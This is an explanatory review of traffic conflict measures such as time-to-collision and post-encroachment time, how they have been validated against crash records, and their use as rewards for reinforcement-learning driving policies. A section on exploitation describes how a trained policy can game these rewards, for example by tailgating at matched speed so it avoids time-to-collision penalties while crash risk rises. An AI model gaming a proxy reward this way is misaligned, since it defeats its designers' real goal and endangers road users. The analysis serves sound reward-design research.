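# Traffic conflict measures as rewards for learned driving policies: validation, blind spots and exploitation

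## What traffic conflict measures are and how they become rewards

A traffic conflict measure, also called a surrogate safety measure or criticality metric, is a proxy for crash risk, computed from road users' positions and speeds. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. Road safety researchers have developed such measures since the late 1960s to judge junctions by their near misses, because crashes at any one place are too rare to provide enough data quickly. Researchers who train automated vehicles now also use these measures in the reward, the score that a learning system is trained to increase.

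### Why crash counts come too slowly

A road authority wants to know a junction's true risk, which is the expected number of crashes per year. For a vehicle, it is the expected number per distance driven. Crashes are weighted by severity where an author states the weights. Nobody can observe an expected number, so the authority counts the crashes that happen and hopes the count is close to it.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) calculates how long crashes must be counted to estimate a junction's risk. Yearly crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, in which the variance equals the mean. Over a period with 100 expected crashes, the standard deviation is therefore 10, and about 95 per cent of junctions with identical true risk will record between 80 and 120. One group of 84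 junctions without signals averaged about 4 crashes a year each, a rate at which 100 crashes take 25 years. Over three years the expected count is 12, and chance alone spreads most actual counts between 5 and 19, so one junction can record almost four times as many crashes as another without being more dangerous.

Short crash records also make useless treatments look effective. The agency gives the example of 84 junctions that all have a true rate of 4 crashes a year. After three years, about eight of them will have had at least 16 crashes by chance, or 5.3 a year. A consultant then gives these eight a treatment that does nothing, which the agency calls "safety water". Over the next three years their rate returns to 4 a year, and the treatment appears to have cut crashes by a quarter. (The agency gives the fall as 33 per cent, but that is how far 5.3 exceeds 4.) Statisticians call this regression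 to the mean, and it can bias results even with six years of data.

Waiting longer is also a problem, because a junction's layout and traffic seldom stay the same for a decade. Police records also cover only some crashes. According to the review *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users*, under-reporting is a particular problem for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

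Near misses are far more common than crashes. A Federal Highway Administration study, which included a comparison with crash records at 83 intersections, found about 20,000 conflicts for every crash. If that ratio held at a junction with 4 crashes a year, there would be about 220 conflicts a day, and observers would see more conflicts in a week than crashes in a century.

### From brake lights to measurements

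A traffic conflict is an event in which two road users come so close in space and time that they would risk colliding if neither changed course or speed. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong point out in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that this definition is counterfactual, because it describes an event without a crash that would have ended in one had things gone differently. Usually the crash was avoided because somebody braked or swerved.

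Perkins and Harris (1968) developed the traffic conflict technique at General Motors and described it in *Traffic conflict characteristics*. They distinguished over twenty types of conflict, which observers recognised by evasive actions such as braking or swerving. In 1972 Hayward introduced time to collision (TTC) to measure the severity of conflicts. Several European countries then built their own techniques. Swedish researchers measured TTC when a road user began evasive action and counted values under 1.5 seconds as serious. British and French teams relied on trained judgement of how hard the road users had braked or swerved. *The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) traces how a 1977 workshop in Oslo agreed on a common definition and how teams from several countries compared their techniques on the same streets in Malmö, Sweden, in 1983.

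Eight teams watched three intersections in Malmö for 47 hours and recorded nearly 1,000 conflicts. Kraay (1985), in *An International Study on the Calibration of Traffic Conflict Techniques*, reports that the team with the most conflicts listed over four times as many as the team with the fewest. When teams recorded the same event, however, they largely agreed on how severe it was, and minimum time to collision (TTC) tracked their ratings better than any other quantity measured from video. This is evidence that trained observers share a sense of danger, but the study was not designed to test whether that sense matches the crash record.

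The fieldwork also exposed a weakness in defining conflicts by evasive action. The cameras recorded three slight collisions, and no one took evasive action in any of them. An observer who looks for brake lights misses such events and also counts a lot of ordinary braking. A measure that needs only positions and speeds avoids both problems, and a computer can calculate it.

### The formulas

The formulas below for measures taken at a single moment and for post-encroachment time follow *SSM Device*, a documentation page for SUMO, the German Aerospace Center's traffic simulator. The two TTC totals follow *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, a review by Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021). The first three rows use the example of a car driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 20 m behind another driving at 10 m/s. In the formulas, g is the gap between the cars, v is the follower's speed, Δv is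 the follower's speed minus the leader's, and τ is the threshold beyond which an event counts as a conflict or draws a penalty.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | Example | When known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | g / Δv if the follower is faster, otherwise infinite | s | 20 / 10 = 2 s | At every instant |
| Time headway | g / v | s | 20 / 20 = 1 s | At every instant |
| Required deceleration (DRAC) | Δv² / (2g) if the follower is faster, otherwise 0 | m/s² | 100 / 40 = 2.5 m/s² | At every instant |
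| Post-encroachment time (PET) | second user's entry time − first user's exit time | s | 10.2 − 9.0 = 1.2 s | After the event |
| Time exposed TTC (TET) | total time during which TTC ≤ τ | s | 2 s | After the event |
| Time integrated TTC (TIT) | sum of (τ − TTC) × time step, over the steps where TTC ≤ τ | s² | 1 s² | After the event |

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it closes. If neither changes speed, TTC falls by one second every second. Two road users who are not on a collision course have no finite TTC, which matters a good deal at junctions. There, TTC is the time the second vehicle needs to reach the shared patch of road, provided the first will still be on it. A car 30 m away travelling at 15 m/s arrives in 2 seconds. If the other car needs 2.5 seconds to clear the patch, the TTC is 2 seconds, but if it needs only 1.5 seconds,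 the cars miss each other by half a second and the TTC is infinite. Westhofen and colleagues advise against relying on TTC alone at urban intersections for this reason.

DRAC is the gentlest constant braking that avoids contact, assuming the leader holds its speed. A follower braking at a rate b closes a further distance of Δv² / (2b) before the two speeds match, and setting that distance equal to the gap gives the required b. DRAC also equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at a fixed TTC of 2 seconds, a car that closes twice as fast needs twice the braking. SUMO offers a variant that first subtracts a reaction time from the TTC. With a reaction time of one second, the example's 2.5 m/s² becomes 5 m/s², which is hard braking. At a crossing, the required deceleration is the rate that brings the second car to the patch just as the first leaves it. In the example above, with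 2.5 seconds to clear, that rate is 2.4 m/s².

Headway depends on the follower's speed but not the leader's, so it has a finite value whenever a moving car has another ahead of it, even when the leader is pulling away. PET involves no prediction. It is the number of seconds by which two road users missed each other, and each encounter yields one value, when the second user enters the patch of road they share. *Integrating Naturalistic Insights in Objective Multi-Vehicle Safety Framework* (2024) treats the leader's present position as the shared patch, which makes PET in car-following identical to headway.

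Suppose the threshold is 3 seconds and the TTC falls steadily from 3 to 2 seconds over one second, then rises steadily back to 3 over the next. The TET is 2 seconds. The TIT is the area of the dip below the threshold, a triangle 2 seconds wide and 1 second deep, which is 1 s². If the TTC instead fell to 1 second and recovered within the same two seconds, the TIT would double and the TET would not change. Minderhoud and Bovy proposed both measures in 2001 because the minimum TTC does not measure how long the danger lasted.

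Thresholds differ between techniques and determine which events count as conflicts. SUMO's defaults are 3 seconds for TTC, 3 m/s² for DRAC and 2 seconds for PET, so the two cars in the table are in conflict by TTC but not by DRAC at the same instant. The Dutch observation technique treats a minimum TTC under 1.5 seconds or a PET under 1 second as critical, so it would count neither the car-following example nor the PET of 1.2 seconds. Researchers chose the common thresholds by observing cars with human drivers. Some recent measures do not use a fixed formula. For example, *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores the distance between two road users by comparing it with the spacings that a learned statistical model predicts for the same context.

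Westhofen and colleagues call measures that exist at every instant "scene level" and those that describe a whole event "scenario level". An analyst can always turn a scene-level measure into a scenario-level one by taking its minimum, average or sum over time. A scenario-level measure can't be converted back, but a forecast can sometimes supply a value at each instant. Predictive encroachment time, for example, is the PET that would result if two road users followed the paths a motion model predicts, and it has a value at each moment before they meet. The distinction matters more for a learning system than for an observer with a recording, because the system needs a score several times a second and cannot wait for the event to end.

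### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a policy, the rule that turns what a driving system observes into a planned path or a control action. In a simulator, the policy acts, the traffic advances by a fraction of a second, and a formula returns a number, the reward. This cycle repeats, and the sum of the rewards over one drive is the return. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe most training algorithms as alternating between estimating the current policy's expected return from experience and changing the policy to increase it. The policy is not given instructions on how to drive, so whatever it learns about safety comes from the reward formula and the traffic it encounters.

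The most direct safety reward would be a large penalty for each crash and nothing else. But once a policy has learned to avoid most collisions, it rarely receives that penalty, so the algorithm has little basis for judging which of two crash-free drives was more dangerous. A conflict measure provides a signal at every step. Adding such hints about how to drive to a reward for the outcome is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving that they surveyed. One of those rewards encouraged the car to increase its distance from other vehicles.

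A simple example is *Z-Merge* (2025), which trains cars to join a motorway from a slip road. It penalises a car for colliding or for having a TTC of 1.2 seconds or less to the vehicle ahead. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) also applies its TTC penalty only below a threshold, and adds a fixed penalty of 50 points for any collision. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) penalises headway below a threshold and rewards speed and reaching the target lane. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress along the route by several factors, one of which lowers it when TTC is poor. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists a reward term based on PET, the time between the learning car's departure from a conflict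 area and another vehicle's arrival there.

The totals over time also appear in rewards, often unnamed. Suppose a reward deducts one point for each 0.1-second step in which the TTC is under 3 seconds. The deductions over a drive then total ten times the TET in seconds, and each of the two-second dips described earlier leads to a deduction of about 20 points. If the deduction at each step is instead proportional to the shortfall below 3 seconds, the sum is proportional to the TIT, and the deduction for the deeper dip is twice as large as for the other. The shape of the penalty therefore determines which total the policy is trained to reduce.

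### What changes when the measure is the target

These rewards are all meant to lower crash risk, but their conflict terms measure something else that usually goes along with low risk. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer rewards in place of the actual goal, and an exploit is behaviour that raises the reward without serving that goal. For example, a car following another at 20 m/s with a gap of 5 m, at exactly the same speed, has an infinite TTC and a required deceleration of zero, but a headway of only a quarter of a second. It receives no TTC penalty, so if the reward also favours progress in dense traffic, training may well produce this kind of tailgating. Knox and colleagues call such openings "learnable loopholes". They also show that a sensible-looking term can work against safety, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

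*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the general problem of using measures as targets to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that monetary indicators broke down once central banks adopted them as targets. Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In machine learning, the measure is a target from the start, because training consists of pushing it up or down. The severity of the problem varies, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses formal results on when optimizing a proxy still helps the true goal and when it starts to harm it.

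The drivers who crossed the Malmö intersections in 1983 had nothing to gain from a higher TTC, so the measure described behaviour that took no account of it. The same is true of people recorded on video. *AgenticConflictLens* (Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI system to find conflicts in 96 hours of street footage from Bellevue and New York, and the people filmed do not adjust their driving to its criteria. But when a policy is trained on a conflict measure, the measure shapes its behaviour, so evidence that the measure predicts crashes among drivers who ignore it may not hold for that policy. Westhofen and colleagues list minimising such a measure among its recognised uses in automated driving, but they warn that the older measures, including TTC, arose from the analysis of human behaviour and need great care when engineers apply them to automated driving.

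Davis and colleagues draw on an identity from the traffic researcher Ezra Hauer, in which the expected number of crashes equals the number of conflicts multiplied by the crash-to-conflict ratio, the chance that a conflict ends in a crash. In their model, that ratio depends on how well road users evade once they are in a conflict. Conflict counts are informative about crashes as long as the ratio stays roughly stable, as it may among human drivers on similar roads. But a reward that penalises conflicts trains a policy to have fewer of them without constraining the ratio. If training halves the number of conflicts but makes the remaining ones three times as likely to end in a crash, the reward improves while the number of crashes rises by half.

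## Checking a measure against crash records

If conflicts are a good guide to crash risk, places with more conflicts should have more crashes. To check this, researchers count conflicts at many sites, usually junctions or stretches of road, and collect several years of crash records for the same sites. They fit a model that predicts each site's crashes from its conflicts, and compare it with a model that uses traffic volume alone.

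### Why traffic volume is the benchmark

A busy junction has more conflicts and more crashes than a quiet one because more vehicles meet there. The two counts would therefore rise and fall together even if conflicts were no indication of danger. Road authorities usually know the traffic volume already, so at an existing junction a conflict count is worth collecting only if it improves on crash predictions made from volume alone. A correlation that comes entirely from volume is also no reason to train a policy on the measure, because the policy cannot control how many other vehicles are on the road.

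The comparison needs a model suited to crash counts. If all sites with the same traffic and layout had the same true risk, their counts would follow a Poisson distribution. Real sites also differ in ways that nobody has recorded, so their counts spread more widely than that. *Fundamentals and Data Collection Part 2* (2021), a set of lecture slides on crash data, recommends letting the Poisson mean vary from site to site according to a gamma distribution. This mixture is the negative binomial distribution. For a site with an expected count of μ,

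variance = μ + μ² / κ

The first term comes from chance, and the second from real differences in risk that the model's predictors do not explain. The researchers estimate κ from the data. Among sites with the same predicted count, the true risk has a standard deviation of 1/√κ times its mean, so a κ of 4 means a standard deviation of 50 per cent of the mean. Better predictors leave less unexplained variation and give a larger κ.

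### The 2008 federal validation

In 2008 the Federal Highway Administration published a validation that included the comparison with volume. It tested the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), a program Gettman, Pu, Sayed and Shelby had written for the agency, which reads vehicle paths from a traffic simulator and lists the conflicts. They modelled 83 junctions in British Columbia with four arms and traffic signals in the VISSIM simulator, and ran the morning peak hour five times for each junction with different random seeds. They counted an event as a conflict if the TTC fell to 1.5 seconds or less and the PET to 5 seconds or less. The crash records came from insurance claims over at least three years and covered only crashes between vehicles, excluding those that involved pedestrians or cyclists.

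The average junction had 56 conflicts in the simulated hour and 38 crashes a year. *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, the Federal Highway Administration's summary of the project, gives a ratio of 20,000 simulated conflicts to one crash, which varied by type of conflict and is only an order of magnitude. Daily traffic was about 25 times peak-hour traffic, so scaling the hourly conflicts up to a year gives about 13,500 conflicts per crash. The same scaling gives roughly 19,000 per crash for rear-end conflicts, 6,000 for lane changes and only about 100 for crossing conflicts, in which one vehicle cuts across another's path.

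The total number of conflicts was therefore almost entirely a count of rear-end conflicts. Rear-end events made up 94 per cent of conflicts but 68 per cent of crashes, while crossing events made up 0.2 per cent of conflicts and 20 per cent of crashes. Part of this gap is an artefact of the method, because the give-way rules the team added to stop simulated cars from driving through one another also removed risky turns. The PET limit excluded further cases, such as a turning car that stopped and waited more than five seconds before completing its turn.

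The team ran five tests. The table below compares the results for simulated conflicts with those for daily traffic volume. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings of the junctions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With 83 junctions, a value above 0.22 is statistically significant at the 95 per cent level.

| Test | Simulated conflicts | Traffic volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rank junctions by all crashes | 0.46 | 0.79 |
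| 2. Rank junctions by rear-end crashes | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 2. Rank junctions by lane-change crashes | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 2. Rank junctions by crossing crashes | too few conflicts to test | 0.50 |
| 3. Predict yearly crashes (R²) | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 4. Find junctions with more crashes than their volume predicts | 1 of 20 found; rank correlations 0.00 and 0.03 | not applicable |
| 5. The same for rear-end crashes | 1 of 19 found; rank correlations −0.11 and −0.06 | not applicable |

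Simulated conflicts correlated significantly with crashes, but volume did better wherever the team could compare the two. In the third test, the conflict model was

crashes per year = 0.119 × (conflicts per hour)^1.419

and the volume model used the daily traffic on the major and minor roads. The R² in this test is the share of the real differences between junctions that a model explains, leaving aside the chance variation in crash counts. The estimates of κ lead to the same conclusion in more concrete terms. With no predictor at all, the junctions' true crash rates spread around their average by about 69 per cent. Among junctions with the same number of conflicts, the spread is 53 per cent, and among junctions with the same traffic volumes it is 39 per cent. (A simpler straight-line fit to the logarithms of conflicts and crashes gave an R² of only 0.27.)

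The Federal Highway Administration regards an R² of 0.41 as normal for a crash model. It cites a study by Vogt of 205 rural intersections in California and Michigan, where ordinary crash models reached 0.31 to 0.51, depending on the type of intersection, and averaged 0.41. In other studies, models for urban junctions with signals reached 0.25 to 0.41. But R² also depends on the sites, because junctions that differ greatly in traffic are easier to tell apart than similar ones, so the fairer benchmark is the 0.68 obtained from traffic volume at the same 83 junctions.

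The fourth test accounts for traffic volume most directly. The team used volume to predict the number of crashes and, separately, the number of conflicts at each junction. They then listed the junctions with clearly more crashes than predicted and those with clearly more conflicts than predicted. The lists had 20 and 12 junctions, with one in common, whereas two random lists of those lengths would share about three. The team also ranked the junctions by how far they exceeded the predictions, once as a ratio and once as a difference, and neither ranking by conflicts was related to the ranking by crashes. Simulated conflicts did not help to find the dangerous junctions once volume was accounted for.

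This result may not hold for conflicts in general. The simulations covered only the morning peak, and traffic in that hour accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in daily traffic, so the conflict counts reflected less of the day than the volume figures did. Simulated conflicts also depended so closely on traffic that they varied by only about 16 per cent among junctions with the same peak-hour volumes, which left little variation that could have matched the crash records. Simulated drivers follow the same rules at every junction, so the counts could not reflect poor sight lines or local driving habits. The agency considers these rankings inconclusive because crashes and conflicts grew with traffic at different rates. Doubling the traffic on both roads multiplied predicted crashes by 3.3 but predicted conflicts by only 1.7. If those figures are right, the chance that a conflict ends in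 a crash nearly doubles, so the ratio of crashes to conflicts is not constant even across junctions of one type in one province.

The choice of simulator also had a large effect. The team modelled five more junctions in four simulators. For the morning peak hour, the simulators produced 85, 271, 427 and 2,178 conflicts at the first junction and, in the same order, 181, 997, 565 and 2,242 at the second. The second junction had more conflicts in all four, but its count ranged from 3 per cent higher to nearly four times as high. Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues, in *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety*, explain that common traffic simulators were designed to study traffic flow and lack some components that safety analysis needs. They also say that experience with SSAM is limited and that its results do not all agree.

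The agency thinks conflicts can be useful even if they don't outperform volume, because volume models exist only for familiar layouts and engineers also want to compare designs that nobody has built. The project tested this on 11 pairs of designs, such as a roundabout and a diamond interchange, by comparing SSAM's results with those of standard crash formulas. Often one design had more conflicts while the other had more severe ones, and the agency did not settle how to weigh number against severity.

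### Conflicts filmed on the street

Field studies count conflicts between real drivers, which avoids the simulator's errors. One is *Video-based Conflict, Speeding, and Crash Correlation in Bellevue (WA) United States* (2020), which the road safety organisation Together for Safer Roads produced with the city of Bellevue and Transoft Solutions, whose software analysed the video. Cameras filmed 40 junctions for 16 hours a day, and the analysis used one week from September 2019. The software measured PET for every pair of road users whose paths crossed. The crash records covered the filming period and the three years before it. The team removed rear-end crashes, because PET does not suit them, and crashes with cyclists, because the records did not give the cyclist's direction.

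The team then fitted a model to the ten junctions with the most crashes, which had 96 between them. The model predicts crashes from traffic volume and the number of conflicts with a PET under 3 seconds. With volume held constant, doubling the number of conflicts goes with about 21 per cent more crashes, a statistically significant effect (coefficient 0.276, standard error 0.049). The coefficient for volume is 0.351, but its standard error is nearly as large, so it is unclear whether volume matters at all. The model's pseudo-R² is 0.38. The Bellevue result appears to reverse the federal result from British Columbia, where volume predicted crashes better than conflicts did.

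However, the choice of junctions could account for much of this reversal. The team kept only the ten with the most crashes, which excluded the quiet junctions with few crashes that make volume look like a good predictor. Among those ten, the rank correlation between crashes and traffic volume (derived from the study's conflict counts and conflict rates) is about −0.13, compared with 0.79 in British Columbia. The correlation between crashes and conflicts is 0.44, which ten junctions could easily produce by chance. Dividing crashes and conflicts by traffic volume raises it to 0.70, but some of that increase is artificial, since two quantities divided by the same number tend to move together.

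The adjustment for volume is also incomplete. The team fitted the model to pairs of movements, such as left-turning cars and oncoming traffic, but adjusted only for the total volume at the junction. A junction with many left-turning cars will have more conflicts and more crashes involving left turns, even if each turn is as safe as anywhere else. The conflict count may therefore still reflect how many cars make each movement rather than how dangerous the movement is.

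The study also examines 112th Avenue and Main Street, the junction with the most crashes. According to Together for Safer Roads, the three movements with the highest crash rates there also had the highest conflict rates. The published figures support this for two of the three, both left turns, but the third ranks fifth for crashes. The junction had only 14 crashes spread over a dozen movements, so even a match on all three would not be strong evidence.

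The team also tested a second measure, the share of drivers who exceeded the speed limit. It had no detectable relation to crashes (p = 0.55), although speeding is a well-known danger. The team suggests several explanations, including that the measure captured how often people sped rather than by how much, and that the team had excluded rear-end crashes. A measure of dangerous behaviour can therefore fail this kind of check because of how researchers define it.

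Earlier field studies relied on human observers. Sayed and Zein (1998), as summarised by Together for Safer Roads, used 94 conflict surveys and found a strong relationship between conflicts and collisions only at junctions with signals.

### Hard braking across two states

The newest large study, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of small samples. It compared hard braking with crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia, with some 1.7 million crashes over ten years. The braking data came from Android Auto, Google's in-car software, which recorded an event whenever a vehicle slowed more sharply than a set threshold. Unlike TTC and PET, hard braking can be measured without information about the other road user. Observers at General Motors looked for something similar in the 1960s, but a computer now detects it from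 wheel speed.

This model calculates the expected number of crashes on a segment by multiplying its traffic volume, its length, the number of years and a crash rate that depends on hard braking and on features of the road. This tests whether segments with more hard braking per mile driven have more crashes per mile driven, which is better than comparing totals because busy roads have more of both. The model assumes that crashes grow in proportion to traffic. In the British Columbia model they grew considerably faster, and if that also happens on these roads, the braking term could still include some of the effect of heavy traffic.

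The braking coefficient was positive and statistically significant in both states, but much larger in Virginia (0.23) than in California (0.02). If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with 17 per cent more crashes per mile in Virginia and 1.4 per cent more in California. The California effect is tiny, but with this many segments even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, infrastructure and driving behaviour may explain the gap between the states, but they did not test which is responsible.

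Li and colleagues' case study shows how small the California coefficient is. On a short stretch of freeway where US-101 and Interstate 880 meet, traffic joining and leaving has to cross within about 100 metres. The stretch had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the average for the state's freeways. But in the California model, a 70-fold increase in hard braking goes with only about 9 per cent more crashes, whereas the presence of a ramp more than triples the crash rate. Most of the danger here comes from the road layout, which is visible on a map. Li and colleagues do not report how much worse their model fits without the braking term, which a road authority would need to know to judge whether the data are worth buying.

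They also plot average crash rates for groups of segments with similar braking rates, and the averages rise steadily with the braking rate. This is good evidence of a trend across the network, but averaging over thousands of segments hides how much individual segments depart from that trend, and an authority has to make decisions about individual segments.

In *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Google's announcement of the work, Arora and Li (2026) suggest using hard braking as a leading measure, one that gives warning before crashes accumulate. The study did not test this, because its braking data came from recent months and its crash data from the preceding years. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch limits their result to fairly stable factors, such as road layout and local driving habits. To show that braking gives early warning, researchers would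 have to compare braking data with crashes that happened afterward.

### Thresholds and the shortage of validation

These studies used different definitions of a conflict. Arun, Sayed, Mannering and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Traffic Conflict-Based Safety Measures*, examined 386 studies of intersections from 2010 to 2019. TTC and PET were the most common measures in every context, but the thresholds researchers chose for them varied with the traffic environment, the data source and the purpose of the study. There is therefore no standard threshold to copy, and the review does not establish which threshold best separates dangerous events from harmless ones.

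The choice of threshold has a large effect on the count. In Bellevue, all 40 junctions together had about 20,000 conflicts with a PET under 2 seconds in the week of the analysis. With a threshold of 3 seconds, ten of the junctions had nearly 48,000. The team chose 2 seconds because people take about 1.5 seconds to react, and added a small margin. By that reasoning, an automated vehicle with a different reaction time would need a different limit.

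A low value also does not prove that anyone was in danger. *Evaluating the reliability of automatically generated pedestrian and bicycle crash surrogates* (Sengupta, Guler and colleagues, 2023) used video from fifteen junctions in Pennsylvania. Reviewers watched 1,470 events in which a pedestrian or cyclist and another road user, usually a car, had a PET under 3 seconds, and they confirmed only 89, or 6 per cent, as conflicts. PET can be low when both parties are aware of the situation and nobody is in danger, for example when a driver waits for a pedestrian to pass and then pulls away behind them. The reviewers' criteria were partly subjective, since they considered recklessness and non-verbal communication, and their verdicts are not crash records. But if those verdicts were even roughly right, a penalty on every PET under 3 seconds would mostly apply to encounters that were not conflicts.

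Another way to choose a threshold is to pick the one that best fits the crash records. Gousios, Garber and Liu (2009), in *Simulation Based Validation Of Time To Collision As A Safety Performance Surrogate*, simulated part of an interstate highway in Northern Virginia and compared the conflicts with six years of crashes. They tried two definitions of TTC and several thresholds, found a significant correlation, and identified the thresholds that worked best. This ties the threshold to real crashes, but a threshold chosen as the best of several on one road will usually fit that road better than it fits others. A fair check would apply the chosen threshold, unchanged, to a road that wasn't used to choose it.

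Few studies validate conflict measures against crash records, and Arun and colleagues list this among the critical gaps in the field. They also found few studies of sites other than junctions with signals, no suitable way to estimate crash risk by severity, and no suitable measures for pedestrians and cyclists. An engineer who wants a measure for motorway merging or unmarked pedestrian crossings therefore has much less evidence than the popularity of TTC suggests. The hard-braking study covers many more kinds of road, but it tests a different measure.

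### Ranking places and ranking drivers

A correlation across sites can justify ranking them. If a city has the same drivers throughout, and junctions with more conflicts per vehicle tend to have more crashes per vehicle, it makes sense to inspect the junctions with the most conflicts first. This is a modest use, given how the federal results changed after adjusting for traffic volume. It also depends on the driving population staying much the same as during the study.

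Someone comparing two policies needs something else. Between junctions, the road changes while the drivers remain much the same. Between policies, the roads are the same and the driver changes. A conflict count ranks policies correctly only if they have about the same crash-to-conflict ratio, and no comparison of sites tests that, because none of them varies the driver in a controlled way. The ratio already differs between types of conflict, and apparently between quiet and busy junctions, even with ordinary human drivers. (Extreme value methods, which estimate crash rates from the closest near misses, and studies of individual crashes approach the link between conflicts and crashes differently.)

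Li and colleagues cite two conditions that Guo and colleagues set for using near-crashes in place of crashes when studying driver distraction. Near-crashes and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Comparisons between sites test only the second condition. Among human drivers, hard braking and crashes probably do share causes, such as sudden queues, short merges and inattention, so a road with a lot of hard braking is worth investigating. But a policy that never brakes hard would score perfectly on this measure and still hit anything that only hard braking could have avoided.

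## Estimating crash rates from extreme conflicts

Comparing sites takes years of crash records, and a new junction or a newly trained policy has none. A second approach treats crashes as the most extreme conflicts. A TTC of zero means contact, so if conflicts become rarer in a regular way as TTC falls from 1.5 seconds to 1 and then to 0.5, an analyst can fit a curve to their frequency and extend it to a TTC of zero. This method uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists and insurers use to estimate the risk of floods and losses larger than any on record.

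Campbell first applied extreme value theory to road safety in 1996, according to Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, developed it into a way to estimate crash frequency without crash records. Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018), in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, see a major advantage in that the method does not assume a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts, but estimates the chance of a crash from how the conflicts vary. However, the analyst has to assume that events change smoothly enough to infer the frequency of rare ones from common ones.

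### The calculation

The most common version has five steps.

1. Take the minimum TTC of each encounter and choose a threshold τ. Encounters with a lower minimum count as extreme conflicts.
2. Put a minus sign in front of each TTC, because the standard formulas describe unusually large values. A TTC of 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5, one of 0.5 seconds becomes −0.5, and a crash is at 0.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the conflicts pass the threshold. It has two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ.
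4. Calculate the share of the fitted distribution that lies at or beyond zero. This is the chance that an extreme conflict is a crash:

   P(crash) = (1 + ξτ / σ)^(−1/ξ)

5. Multiply by the number of extreme conflicts, and scale up from the hours observed to a year.

The generalised Pareto distribution is used because Pickands showed in 1975 that, for a wide range of underlying distributions, the part beyond a threshold approaches this form as the threshold becomes more extreme. The scale σ describes how far past the threshold conflicts typically go, and the shape ξ describes how the tail ends. The tail thins out slowly and has no limit if ξ is positive, but stops σ/|ξ| past the threshold if ξ is negative. If it stops before zero, the formula no longer applies and the estimated chance of a crash is nil.

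A threshold that is too lenient includes ordinary driving in the sample and biases the fit, while one that is too strict leaves few conflicts and makes the estimate very uncertain. Analysts usually plot the average excess against the threshold and look for the point where the line becomes straight and the fitted parameters stop changing. They can read the same plot differently, and some instead take the most extreme 10 or 12 per cent of conflicts.

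Songchitruksa and Tarko originally used blocks of time instead of a threshold. In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, they divided eight hours of observation into 32 quarter-hours and modelled the shortest PET from each. They then calculated the chance that the shortest PET in a quarter-hour would be zero or less and added up those chances over a year of daylight. Blocks avoid the choice of threshold but discard a lot of data, because a busy quarter-hour may contain several serious conflicts and only the shortest PET is used. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, still prefer blocks because they consider the threshold version highly sensitive to the threshold chosen.

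### How fragile the extrapolation is

Suppose a hypothetical junction has a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a fitted scale of 0.4 seconds. If the shape is −0.20, the bracket in the formula equals 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and its fifth power is 1/1,024. Changing the shape to −0.25 reduces the bracket to 0.0625, and its fourth power is 1/65,536. The table adds two more shapes and the number of conflicts each curve predicts at TTCs an observer could see.

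| Shape ξ | Conflicts with TTC under 1 s, per 1,000 | Conflicts with TTC under 0.5 s, per 1,000 | Estimated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 251 | 44 | 1 per 247 conflicts |
| −0.20 | 237 | 31 | 1 per 1,024 |
| −0.25 | 223 | 20 | 1 per 65,536 |
| −0.30 | 209 | 10 | none |

If the junction has 100,000 extreme conflicts a year, the second row implies 98 crashes a year and the third implies 1.5. Yet in a sample of 200 conflicts, the two curves predict about six and four with a TTC under half a second, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. When Yue and colleagues fitted the distribution at three junctions, using thresholds read from plots, the standard deviation of each shape estimate was about 0.06, which is larger than the step from one row of the table to the next.

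A good fit to the observed conflicts does little to confirm the crash estimate, because the curve's shape is estimated only from TTCs above zero. Small errors there grow very large when the curve is extended to zero.

### Estimates compared with recorded crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko tested their method on right-angle collisions at twelve junctions with signals. They observed each junction for eight hours and compared the estimates with four years of crash records. Seven of the twelve estimates fell within the confidence intervals calculated from the crash counts. Nearly all would have done so if the estimates were accurate, but eight hours of observation left them very uncertain. A simulation suggested that three to six weeks of observation, much longer than most conflict studies last, would give confidence intervals about as narrow as those from four years of crashes.

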